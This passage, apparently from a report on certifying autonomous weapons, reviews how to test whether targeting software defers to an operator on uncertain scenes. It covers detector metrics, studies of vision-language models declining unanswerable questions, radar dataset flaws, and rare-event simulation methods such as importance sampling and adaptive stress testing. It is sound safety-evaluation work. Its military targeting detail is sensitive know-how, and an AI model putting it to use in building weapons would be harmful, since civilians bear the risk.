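Research on out-of-distribution inputs uses other scores. A detector rates how familiar each image is and rejects those below a threshold. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines two common measures. AUROC is the chance that a familiar image gets a higher rating than an unfamiliar one. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Some researchers instead define FPR@95 as the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly rejects when its threshold rejects 95% of unfamiliar ones, which is closer to the everyday meaning of a false alarm rate.

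*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) reports FPR@95 for an aircraft classifier given unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones. An ordinary network scored 63.8%, and an improved method scored 53.0% with an AUROC of 86%. The table shows the result under each definition of FPR@95 for a hypothetical drone that uses the improved detector and has a million encounters, one in 10,000 of which involves an unfamiliar object.

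| What the 53% measures | Missed deferrals, of 100 unfamiliar objects | Needless deferrals, of 999,900 familiar ones | Needless deferrals per warranted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs accepted, when 95% of familiar ones are accepted | 53 | about 50,000 | about 1,060 |
| Familiar inputs rejected, when 95% of unfamiliar ones are caught | 5 | about 530,000 | about 5,600 |

Under the survey's definition, the drone attacks more than half of the unfamiliar objects and still sends its operator about 50,000 unnecessary questions. Under the reverse definition, it detects nearly all of the unfamiliar objects but defers in more than half of its ordinary encounters. The drone wouldn't be much use in either case, although an AUROC of 86% sounds respectable. A certifier should ask a supplier for both error rates at the threshold the weapon will use.

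Test results depend as much on the choice of unfamiliar images as on the detector. In the same work, an ordinary network trained on cars averaged 18% when the unfamiliar inputs came from general collections of scenes, textures, plants and animals. Spotting a harvester among howitzers is more like the aircraft test, so a supplier who tests a vehicle classifier on pictures of forests will report an overly favorable result.

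### Whether vision-language models decline

Several studies in 2026 tested recent commercial models on images or video that didn't support an answer. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,721 questions about 598 video clips of household activities and other daily tasks. They labeled 661 answerable, 631 unanswerable and 429 "guessable", meaning visible clues narrowed down the answer without settling it. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) altered illustrated exam questions and long documents until the evidence no longer supported an answer.

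All four studies asked the questions twice, once plainly and once with a prompt to consider declining. In the second version, Zhang and colleagues let the model choose to answer, guess or refuse. He and Chen asked only whether a viewer could reliably answer from the image, Pramono and colleagues told the model to admit when the evidence was insufficient, and Madhusudhan and colleagues warned it of consequences for wrong answers.

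| Model | Study | Unanswerable questions declined, plain | Unanswerable questions declined, prompted | Answerable questions declined, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Zhang and colleagues | 48% | 78% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Zhang and colleagues | 39% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | He and Chen | 23% | 97% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | He and Chen | 15% | 99% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | He and Chen | 12% | 89% | 10% |
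| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Pramono and colleagues | 30% | 83% | 4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | Pramono and colleagues | 10% | 57% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Madhusudhan and colleagues | 1% | 42% | about 5% |
| GPT-5 | Madhusudhan and colleagues | 5% | 37% | about 11% |

*The figures for Madhusudhan and colleagues are for the exam questions.*

The results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, so a tester has to use the exact instructions that the weapon's software will contain, and test again if anyone edits them. The results also depend on the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash needlessly declined 0.5% of the answerable questions in one study and 23% in another, which used a different prompt and selected questions whose wording gave few hints.

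GPT-6.1 Terra has the best balance in the table. If one encounter in 10,000 warrants deferral, its prompted rates would mean 22 missed deferrals and about 3,000 needless ones in a million encounters, or 38 needless deferrals for each warranted one it makes. But the 0.3% rate of needless deferral is based on only two refusals in 661 questions. The true rate could be just under 1%, which would mean about 9,500 needless deferrals.

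Models detect some problems with a question or its evidence much more reliably than others. With warnings and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 78.5% of exam questions that Madhusudhan and colleagues had rewritten to ask for unavailable information, but 26% of those whose picture they had masked or cropped. On questions about documents, it declined 86% of the time when they had removed the evidence and 38% when they had added a contradiction. In the physics videos, GPT-5 Pro declined 24% of questions with a false premise and 0.4% of those where the clip ended before the outcome. If weapon software behaves similarly, a dead camera will trigger deferral more reliably than a conflict between a radar signal that indicates an air-defense site and a camera image that shows a school.

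Tests with blank images are a poor substitute for tests with confusing ones. In a smaller set of perturbed items, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Terra declined 73% of questions about a blank video, but 40% of questions about a real video that lacked the answer. When they sent no video, it declined only 5% of the unanswerable questions in the main set. When *OneScene-Bench* (2026) withheld the images, three open models never refused, while Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 spatial questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions.

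Partly hidden objects are closer to what a drone's camera records. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on spatial questions about such objects. No model both refused to answer more than 55% of the unanswerable questions and was right in more than 55% of its refusals.

### Larger models and reasoning

A more capable model may not defer better. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets, mostly of text, and found that model size made little difference to abstention. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average.

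Later work on images found more mixed results. Zhang and colleagues compared three sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL. With a plain prompt, the 2-billion-parameter model declined 6% of unanswerable questions, the 8-billion model 11%, and the 32-billion model 23%. When given the option to refuse, the 8-billion model declined more of them (87%) than the 32-billion model (78%), but it also refused far more of the guessable questions. The reasoning version of the 8-billion model declined more often than the regular version with the plain prompt, but less often when given the option to refuse.

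Pramono and colleagues found that reasoning made one model family decline unanswerable questions more often and another less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 49% of them with reasoning and 34% without it, whereas the reasoning version of a larger Qwen3-VL model declined 29% and the ordinary version 38%. The Qwen reasoning model often expressed doubts in its reasoning but still gave a firm answer. GPT-5 declined 12% with no reasoning and 10% at high effort. A certifier can't assume that a newer model, or one that reasons more, defers better, and has to test each version at each reasoning setting.

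These models may need training in how to respond, because they often already carry information about whether a question is answerable. He and Chen recorded the internal activity of a small open model just before it answered. A simple calculation on that activity ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one about 90% of the time, yet the model declined only 13% of the unanswerable ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap for reasoning models on text. After He and Chen trained their model to choose between answering and declining before writing anything else, it declined 86% of the unanswerable questions, but also 13% of the answerable ones. If one encounter in 10,000 were confusing, a weapon that needlessly deferred at that 13% rate would do so about 130,000 times per million encounters, so the method would need much more work before a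 weapon could use it.

### Radar, infrared and military vehicles

Researchers have tested radar recognition for more than 25 years on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles. Networks now correctly identify the vehicle in about 99% of its test images. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the middle of every image, where the vehicle was, and trained a network on the strip of ground around the edge. The network still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the ground evidently differs from one vehicle's images to another's.

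The test images are also very close to the training images. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) lists the same individual vehicles, by serial number, in both sets. The radar looked down at 17 degrees for the training images and 15 degrees for the test images. A network can do well by recognizing one particular T-72 tank in one field. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced a larger collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle, makes the general point that results under MSTAR's ideal conditions can't show that radar recognition is solved.

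Shaya then used the newer collection to measure how accuracy changes with conditions. A network trained on two simple scenes was right for 97% of other images from those scenes and 23% of images from three more cluttered ones. Removing the background raised accuracy on the cluttered scenes to 31%, so the background had caused some of the errors. In a separate experiment with a fixed amount of training data, average accuracy was 57% when the radar's downward angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45.

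The most useful result for deferral is that gaps in a reference library can lead a network to mistake one vehicle for another. Shaya gave the network images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle and images of ten other types only at an angle 45 degrees away. It identified the ten correctly 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no vehicle had images at the test angle. It mislabeled 89.5% of the images of those ten as one of the 30 types. It did well on the 30, so a user who checked only those would have thought the system competent.

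Shaya concludes that such a gap leads to a confident misidentification rather than low confidence or an "unknown" output. The claim about confidence goes somewhat further than the experiment, which counted labels from a network that had no "unknown" option and did not report its confidence. A confidence threshold might have caught some of the errors. The proposed remedy uses the radar's known angle instead. For each candidate vehicle, the system finds the library image closest to that angle and refers the case to an analyst if the gap is large. Engineers can test this rule as easily as a time limit. It would not catch the harvester, because the library has no images of it, and may have an image of the similar-looking howitzer at exactly the right angle.

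*Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) points out that engineers usually use a few test samples to set the threshold of a detector for unknown radar targets. As more new kinds of target appear, the threshold becomes less accurate and eventually stops filtering them out.

Infrared cameras record heat, and models trained mainly on ordinary photographs interpret infrared images badly. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava and Goel, 2026) tested 25 vision-language models with about 55,000 questions. The models consistently failed at reasoning about temperature and often gave plausible or fixed answers instead. *Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (2026) describes models that chose the correct option but justified it with shapes or headlight reflections rather than heat. An accuracy score counts those answers as successes, though they give a tester little evidence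 of what the model would do with an unfamiliar vehicle at night.

Questions about aerial images can be too easy to guess. *A Benchmark for Ultra-High-Resolution Remote Sensing MLLMs* (2025) removed the images from an existing test, and a text-only model still answered 31% of the questions correctly. Another text-only model got 77% on the questions about whether objects were present and how many there were.

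Public tests on photographs of military vehicles are small. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) used 432 test images of 15 vehicle types without camouflage, but could find photographs of only seven types with camouflage, mostly taken from close up on the ground. For one kind of camouflage, it had 69 images of four vehicles. Even 69 independent trials without an error would support an upper limit of only 4.2% on the failure rate. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) avoided the shortage of images by pasting artificial obstructions over pictures of 18 vehicle types. It measured accuracy, so it shows when recognition fails but not whether the software would have deferred.

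### The Air Force's overconfident algorithm

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a test in which an experimental target recognition program's confidence was badly wrong. Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, spoke about the test in December 2021. The program first received data from a sensor that was searching for one surface-to-surface missile from a slanted angle. The Air Force then switched to a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

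The program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time," General Simpson said. He was more worried that its expected success rate was 90%, which made it "confidently wrong". He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, and didn't think such results should stop the Air Force from pursuing AI for finding targets.

The 90% was the program's own estimate of its success, though people often retell the result as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. The headline, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) repeated in its news digest of December 13, makes that mistake easy. Defense One reports that the program had performed well under the original conditions but gives no accuracy figure for them and no number of images. The figure of "maybe about 25 percent" comes from a talk, not a published result. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can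 tell from this account which of them lowered the accuracy. Shaya's radar results show that a change of angle alone can lower accuracy to about 25%.

Simpson described a failure of calibration, the agreement between a system's confidence and how often it is right. Evaluators measure it by grouping answers with similar confidence and checking what share of each group is correct. If the program rated all its answers at about 90%, only a quarter of them were correct. A ship's gun with the threshold of 0.75 from the earlier example would have fired on every one and been wrong three times in four. A drone with a threshold of 0.999 would have held fire, but the same program might have been 99.9% confident on different images.

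A model's confidence ratings can also be much better at identifying unanswerable questions on one test than on another. Madhusudhan and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and treated low ratings as refusals. On documents, the best cutoff was 4, which caught 77% of the unanswerable questions. On exam questions, the best cutoff was 1, which caught 5.5%, because the model was about equally confident whether or not the picture supported an answer. Both figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the cutoffs using the same test questions. A program that sets a threshold on one kind of imagery has to check it again on every other kind the weapon will use.

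According to Defense One, this is hard to fix for weapons because there are few pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles, whereas car companies can collect more pictures of pedestrians from every angle. The images that would reveal overconfidence are often the ones missing from the training set.

### From an unanswerable question to an uncertain target

Bench tests suit frequent checks. Once a program has built its image set, it can rerun thousands of items after every software change and see within hours whether the rate of missed deferrals has risen. A clear failure is good reason to send the software back, but a good score is weaker evidence, because images from a public set, or close copies of them, may already be in the training data. Pramono and colleagues generated new scenes partly to avoid this, but have since released them, so anyone can now train on them.

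The questions also differ from the decision a weapon makes. In one clip used by Zhang and colleagues, the product name on a bucket is too blurred to read. A model is right to decline to name the product, but a drone doesn't always need such details. It may be unable to tell which model of tank it is facing and still be certain that it is an enemy tank. Conversely, a model may be able to describe everything in a clear picture of a soldier with one raised arm, but the drone should still defer.

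Zhang and colleagues count refusing a guessable question as a mistake, which suits a household assistant, where "probably a wrench" is a helpful answer. But "probably a tank" would often be a reason for a weapon to hold fire. With the plain prompt, all ten models they tested gave a definite answer to at least 93% of the guessable questions. When they trained one model to refuse whenever the evidence was incomplete, it refused 92% of the guessable questions, which they considered a failure. A weapons tester might welcome that result, but the model's refusals of fully answerable questions also rose, from 3% to 16%. A weapon program can't adopt the scores of a general benchmark, so it has to write its own items and answer key, based on the decision to attack.

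Finally, recorded scenes can't respond to the software. Most of these tests use still pictures, and even a video plays the same way whatever the software does. If a drone's software decides to circle the harvester for a better view, the recording can't show the other side. It also doesn't simulate the drone's fuel level or an operator who might fail to answer, so it can't show whether the drone would take a safe fallback action.

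## Searching simulations for rare failures

Unlike a recording, a simulated scene can change in response to the weapon, and the run can continue until the fallback action is complete. Testers can also repeat a dangerous scene millions of times without putting anyone at risk. But random runs rarely produce a failure, so most research in this field is about steering runs toward one. Failures are then much easier to find, but it is harder to work out how often they would happen in real use.

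An automatic gun with a radar and a camera might guard a naval harbor against explosive unmanned boats. It fires at boats that speed toward the quay, but it should hold fire or ask its operator if a boat may have people aboard. In a test of deferral, a run is a failure if the gun fires when the scene's true label is "confusing".

### Why random runs are not enough

The simplest method, called Monte Carlo simulation, draws the weather, boats and other conditions at random in their usual proportions and counts the failures. Suppose the gun fails in one simulated encounter out of a million. The number of failures varies by chance by roughly its own square root, so an estimate with a typical error of 10% needs about 100 failures, and therefore 100 million runs. Tuffin, in *Rare event simulation*, gives the general formula

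*n* = *c*²(1 − μ) / (*r*²μ),

where μ is the failure rate, *r* is the relative error and *c* depends on the confidence required. With *c* = 1, the estimate falls within 10% of the truth about 68% of the time. For 95%, *c* is 1.96 and the gun needs 384 million runs.

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran a test of this size on a simulated car crossing an intersection with a noisy sensor. In the scenario with the fewest collisions, 707.2 million runs produced 1,028 collisions, or 1.45 per million. Running this scenario and three others took a dedicated computer cluster three weeks, even though the researchers had made the sensor noisy enough to "ensure a reasonable failure rate" and their simulator gave the car only four numbers at each step. A weapon program that has to simulate camera images could not do this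 after every software update.

### Importance sampling and the failures it misses

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of scene *x* in real use and *q*(*x*) its probability in the simulator. The estimate of the failure rate is

(1/*n*) Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*),

where *I* is 1 if run *i* ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't. A failure in a scene that the simulator shows 1,000 times too often counts as a thousandth of a failure.

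Suppose thick fog covers the harbor in one encounter out of 1,000, and a fishing boat races for the quay in one out of 100, regardless of the fog. When both happen, the gun fires on the fishing boat one time in ten, so its failure rate is one in a million. Testers set the simulator to produce fog in half of the runs and a racing fishing boat in half. Both then occur in a quarter of the runs, and each such run has a weight of 0.00001/0.25, or 0.00004. In 10,000 runs, the testers expect 2,500 with both conditions and 250 failures. The estimate is 250 × 0.00004/10,000, which is one in a million, with a typical error of about 6%. For a typical error of 10%, they need about 3,900 runs, compared with 100 million if the simulator produced fog and racing boats at their real rates.

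This works because the testers knew where the fault was. Suppose the gun also fires on people riding water scooters out from behind the breakwater, always in clear weather with no racing fishing boat, and that this happens in three encounters per million. Such conditions make up 99% of real encounters but only a quarter of the altered simulator's runs. The chance that this fault appears in 10,000 runs is under 1%, so in nearly every test the testers would report about one failure per million, with an apparent error of 6%, when the true rate is four per million. If the fault did appear once, that run would have a weight of almost 4, and the estimate would jump to about 400 per million. Hardly any single test comes close to the true rate, although statisticians call the method unbiased because the average over all possible tests is correct.

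In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved that the usual checks can miss this mistake. In their example, a quantity follows a bell curve with failures at both ends, but samples are taken around only one. Suppose failures occur above 4 and below −3.6 on a standard bell curve. Samples centered on 4 would give an estimate of about 32 failures per million with a small apparent error, but the true figure is 191 per million. Only about one sample in 70 trillion would land in the missed region.

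They propose training a classifier to outline a region of conditions that contains every failure, then estimating the probability that conditions fall in that region. This probability is an upper limit on the failure rate. A poor classifier makes the limit looser, but it remains valid. The guarantee assumes that making conditions more extreme never turns a failure back into a success. Deferral probably violates this assumption. In haze, the gun may misclassify a fishing boat as an attacker, while in thicker fog it doesn't detect the boat and holds fire.

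Splitting, another remedy, breaks the path to a failure into stages. Testers choose a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure, such as the gun's confidence that a fishing boat is an attacker. They keep the runs that pass a first threshold, start new runs from those, and see which pass the next. The failure rate is the product of the shares that pass each stage, so if one run in ten passes each of six stages, the rate is one in a million. In ideal conditions, testers could estimate that rate with a typical error of 10% using 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in all.

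Splitting depends on a score that rises gradually. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) measures a car's safety by its shortest time to a collision, which usually changes smoothly. A classifier's output may instead jump from "fishing boat" in one frame to "attacker" with 98% confidence in the next, leaving no intermediate stages for splitting to use.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

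Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable path to a failure instead of the failure rate. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. A failure was a near-collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For two aircraft, the search worked as follows:

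1. The simulator placed both aircraft in positions drawn from a statistical model of US radar data, chosen so that a near-collision was likely.
2. At each simulated second, a learning algorithm picked the random number that determined the pilots' next maneuvers. It didn't need access to the inside of the warning software.
3. Each improbable maneuver lowered the run's score. At the end, a near-collision earned a reward, and a miss cost points according to its distance.
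4. The algorithm repeated this many times, and spent more runs on sequences that had scored well.

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 encounters among three. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. In one type of three-aircraft failure, the warning systems sent each other conflicting messages and directed all three pilots to fly at the same climb rate. The developers already knew about this and were working on it. Many of the other failures required pilots to fly in ways they rarely do.

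The researchers chose dangerous starting positions and the algorithm then steered the aircraft toward each other, so the 18% is not a failure rate. Estimates of that rate came from separate, very large simulations. Lee and colleagues cite one set of 75 million encounters in which near-collisions fell from 436 per million with TCAS to 363 with ACAS X.

They also ran the two systems side by side to find encounters that only one of them handled safely. Out of 2,700 starting situations, ten led to a near-collision only with ACAS X and, in a second search, 22 did so only with TCAS. This is a form of differential testing, the term used in the 2024 DoD test manual. It would suit a weapon whose software changes often, because after each update engineers could search for scenes in which the old version deferred and the new one fires.

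### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

Reinforcement learning can also guide tests that estimate a failure rate. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) combines it with importance sampling. In the paper's simulator, the surrounding cars usually drive as people do. At certain moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous maneuver, such as cutting in front of the car under test. Each crash then counts in proportion to how likely the maneuvers before it are in ordinary traffic.

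The network can learn nothing about crashes from uneventful moments, which make up nearly all of traffic, so the researchers removed them from training. In the main experiment, on a 400-meter stretch of two-lane highway, this cut 99.8% of the steps. The car then crashed in about 3,000 runs per million, compared with 0.16 per million in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed. Reaching a precision of 30% took about 91,000 runs instead of 190 million. With a real car in virtual traffic, it took 156 runs on one test track and 117 on another.

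In a variant where the network learned from runs it was steering, crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. A rising number of failures therefore doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

Liu and Feng named the general problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024). When critical events are very rare and a scene has many variables, most data contain almost no information about those events, and making the system safer makes them rarer still. Methods for unbalanced training data usually handle imbalances below 1,000 to one, but in driving the imbalance often exceeds a million to one. Importance sampling also becomes erratic in long, crowded scenes, because a run's weight is the product of one factor for each altered choice. If each altered choice raises the average squared weight by 10%, a hundred of them raise it by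 a factor of about 14,000. Feng and colleagues limited this growth by altering only a few maneuvers.

Feng and colleagues' method depends on large records of normal driving for *p*. A navy may have years of radar tracks of its own harbor in peacetime, and could use them to get *p* for the fishing boats. It has no such record of how civilians would move during an attack, or of what an enemy will try next. Feng and colleagues also varied only the traffic and the roads. They suggest adding weather, which would require more data of the same sort.

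### Scenes written by generative models

More recent work uses generative models to produce the dangerous scenes. Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce sequences of sensor errors that make the car crash. The model generates a batch of errors, the simulator runs them, and the model trains on roughly the 10% that came closest to a collision. After several rounds, most of the errors it generates cause collisions or near misses. For the scenario that took 707 million random runs, training took about 16 hours on one graphics card and needed no crash records.

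Failure rates are harder to estimate from generated scenes. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) observes that classical importance sampling needs an ideal reference distribution or an explicit probability model, which realistic test programs rarely have. A generated video of a foggy harbor may be an excellent test, but it can't be weighted if nobody knows its *p*. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues fitted a statistical model that takes little compute to a system's test results, so that it could both guide the search and help estimate the failure probability.

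Language models can turn written accounts into simulated scenes. *SG-CADVLM* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used crash reports to build driving simulations, 88.1% of which were critical or high-risk, compared with 31.2% for baseline methods. These percentages measure how often the generator produces dangerous scenes and don't show how often the car under test would crash. A weapon program could do the same with reports of friendly fire, though it would have far fewer of them.

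*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) reports that scenarios written by language models in earlier work often contained syntax errors or contradictions. To avoid these errors, the model in its pipeline writes in a formal scenario language, which software then converts into a simulation. Such a language would also help a certifier, who can read a short formal description more easily than thousands of lines of simulator code.

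Other research replaces the simulator with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what a robot's sensors will record after each action. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) added hazards to images of a robot's workspace and used a video model to predict what the robot would do. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand with its gripper. The researchers then rebuilt the scenes with real props and saw the unsafe behaviors the model had predicted. This is good evidence that the predicted failures were real, but it doesn't show how many failures the model missed.

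### Choosing which conditions to cross

A search can spend thousands of runs on one kind of scene and none on another. Combinatorial testing guards against this by making testers cover combinations of conditions systematically. The DoD manual names it among the methods that operational testing should draw on. For the harbor gun, testers might begin with these values:

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
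| Weather | clear, haze, fog, rain, low sun |
| Viewing angle | bow, stern, side, two diagonals, from above |
| Share of the boat hidden | none, a quarter, half, three-quarters |
| Civilian movement | none, anchored, crossing, following the target, racing for the quay |

The four conditions in the table give 600 combinations, which a simulator can easily run. Adding six more conditions with five values each would bring the total to 9.4 million. Testers can instead choose a smaller set of runs in which every pair of values from different conditions appears together at least once. For the table, this takes at least 30 runs, because the six angles and five kinds of weather form 30 pairs and each run covers only one of them. The same runs can also cover pairs from the other columns.

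Testing every pair of values may not be enough. Suppose the gun fails only when there is fog, the camera sees the boat from the bow and another boat is crossing. Weather, angle and movement have 150 combinations, so a set of 35 runs covers at most 35 of them and will probably miss the fault. Covering every group of three values takes at least 150 runs. If the gun fails only one time in ten in the bad combination, testers also have to do each run 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

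The method can miss failures that occur between the listed values. A gun may behave well with visibility of 200 meters and 2 kilometers but fail at 700 meters. Like any enriched test, the method also can't give the failure rate in the harbor by itself. Its best use is probably to supply varied starting points for a search. The DoD manual also suggests using it to check whether the test data include the combinations that occur in the real environment.

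### A search on the harbor gun

To search for missed deferrals, the testers first need rules that label every moment of a run. The simulator records who is aboard each boat, so a program can mark a moment as confusing if the target has people on it or if a civilian boat is within 100 meters of the target. These rules have to apply at the last moment when the gun can still hold fire. Otherwise the search will return cases where a fishing boat swerves in front of a shell already in the air.

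The algorithm then varies the fog, the target's heading, the spray and breakwater that partly hide the target, and the civilian boats, second by second and within physical limits. A run scores well if the gun fires during a confusing moment. If the gun doesn't fire, the run loses more points the further the gun's confidence stayed below its firing threshold. Improbable changes also lose points. Without that penalty, the search would find unrealistic cases, such as a fishing boat travelling at 60 knots with its crew lying flat on the deck. With it, several thousand runs might produce a more useful case, such as a fishing boat racing home ahead of a squall, with spray over its wheelhouse and a second boat crossing behind it.

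A search also helps expose badly written labels. If the limit is 100 meters, many high-scoring runs will have a civilian boat 99 meters away, and the panel has to decide whether those are serious errors. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* raises a similar problem with cars, which may have to run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. Likewise, the gun may face an attacker that is 90 meters from a fishing boat and about to hit a ferry. Testers should settle such cases before the search begins, for the same reason that they label recorded scenes before a trial.

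The penalty for improbable changes makes sense for weather and fishermen but not for an enemy, who may choose a maneuver because it is rare. For enemy actions, testers can drop the penalty and keep only the physical limits. They also need a second search to find needless deferrals. In this search, the true label is "clear" and the algorithm looks for attackers that the gun lets through.

### When a search finds nothing

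Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely one and estimating the probability of failure. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also presents falsification (the search for failures) and probability estimation as different techniques. A certifier has to distinguish between them most carefully when a search finds no failures.

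If a search runs 50,000 simulations of the harbor gun and finds no failures, the zero-failure rule cannot be used to limit the failure rate. The rule would give a limit of 0.006% if the runs were independent confusing encounters in their natural proportions. But the algorithm chose each run on the basis of earlier ones, and 49,000 of them may be variations of a single foggy approach. Lee and colleagues had the same difficulty with the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which they found no near-collision, because they could not tell whether none was possible or the algorithm had failed to find one.

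Testers can measure how well a search finds faults by planting some. Engineers could make 20 altered versions of the gun's software, each with a known fault, and run the search on all of them. If the search finds 18 of these faults but none in the real software, that is some evidence that the real software has no faults of those kinds. It would be very little evidence if the search had found only five of the planted faults.

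Testers need a separate set of runs to estimate the failure rate. They can aim importance sampling at the faults the search found, but the estimate will omit any fault the search missed. To put an upper limit on the failure rate from missed faults, they can add randomly drawn runs in which each kind of encounter is as common as it would be in real use. If three million of these runs produce no new kind of failure, testers can be 95% confident that the missed faults together cause no more than one failure per million encounters. Three million runs would also almost certainly have exposed the water-scooter fault, which should appear about nine times in that many.

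### How closely a simulator matches reality

These are all rates in the simulator. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they match, on average, the results in their model of ordinary traffic. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate simulation can make a vehicle appear safer or more dangerous than it is. For the harbor gun, a simulator that draws fog too evenly might make fishing boats easier to recognize than they are at sea.

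*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) measured the gap between simulated and real performance for robot arms, comparing a learned simulator with real robots on four tasks, with 20 starting positions for each. The results were strongly correlated, but scores were slightly higher in the simulator. The researchers considered this bias acceptable because the simulator still showed which of two control programs was likely to do better. A certifier should be less willing to accept it, because it makes the machine look better than it is.

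*PrimeSim* (2026) compares a world model with a conventional simulator instead of with reality. Eight control programs each started from the same 300 situations. The world model ranked all eight in the same order as the simulator, and its success rates differed from the simulator's by 2.8 percentage points on average and at most 7. Another world model underestimated the success rates of the three best programs by 12 to 18 points.

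A developer choosing between versions needs a simulator that ranks them correctly, and *GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats the correlation between predicted and real success rates as its central measure. Deciding whether a gun's missed-deferral rate is below 1% requires the rate itself, and an error of 2.8 percentage points would make the simulator useless for that decision. The gaps between simulated and real results may also be larger for radar, infrared cameras and frightened civilians than for objects on a table.

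Flaws in a simulator cause more trouble when an algorithm searches it for failures. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes learned simulators in which objects pass through each other, teleport or disappear, and it recommends checking whether a control program can exploit such errors. A search algorithm can exploit them too. If the people on a boat's deck sometimes disappear from the simulation for a few frames, a search for cases where the weapon wrongly fails to defer is likely to find those frames. Engineers can catch these false alarms by replaying each failure in a second simulator or on a range, but they have no comparable way to notice a real failure that a flaw has hidden.

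The DoD manual requires testers to verify, validate and accredit their simulations. Validation means checking that a simulation matches reality well enough for its purpose, and accreditation is an official's decision to accept it for that purpose. When testers link real equipment with simulated forces, the manual directs them to focus on how faithfully the mixed environment represents the system's performance and surroundings.

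*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) advises evaluating a specific claim instead of giving a model one overall safety score. For the harbor gun, the claim might be that the simulated gun makes the same decision as the real one in 99% of confusing scenes when visibility is between 500 and 1,000 meters. To check this, testers could load the real gun with blanks, send remote-controlled fishing boats with dummies on deck past it, and then rebuild each scene in the simulator. They should compare the sensor readings and confidence scores as well as the decisions, because two errors can cancel out and produce the right decision.

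The number of matched scenes limits what testers can prove with the simulator. The real missed-deferral rate can't be higher than the simulated rate plus the share of confusing scenes in which the simulated gun defers and the real one fires. If testers match 299 scenes and find no such disagreement, they can be 95% confident that this share is below 1%. Even ten million simulated runs with no missed deferrals would then support a limit of only about 1% on the real rate. If the real gun deferred in all 299 scenes, those live trials alone would support the same limit.

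Engineers can claim more only if they have other grounds for trusting the simulator, such as a well-tested physical model of how radar reflects from waves. These grounds are weakest for how a neural network behaves in scenes unlike its training data. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that real measurements are expensive and incomplete for rare hazards. Testers will therefore usually have the fewest matched scenes for the conditions in which they rely most on the simulator.

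## Testing against an opponent who tries to fool the system

A failure rate is an average over some mix of cases. In war, the enemy creates some of those cases, and can do so after watching how the weapon behaves. The Pentagon's policy therefore requires evidence that a weapon works against adaptive adversaries, and testers look for that evidence with red teams, groups of people who play the enemy.

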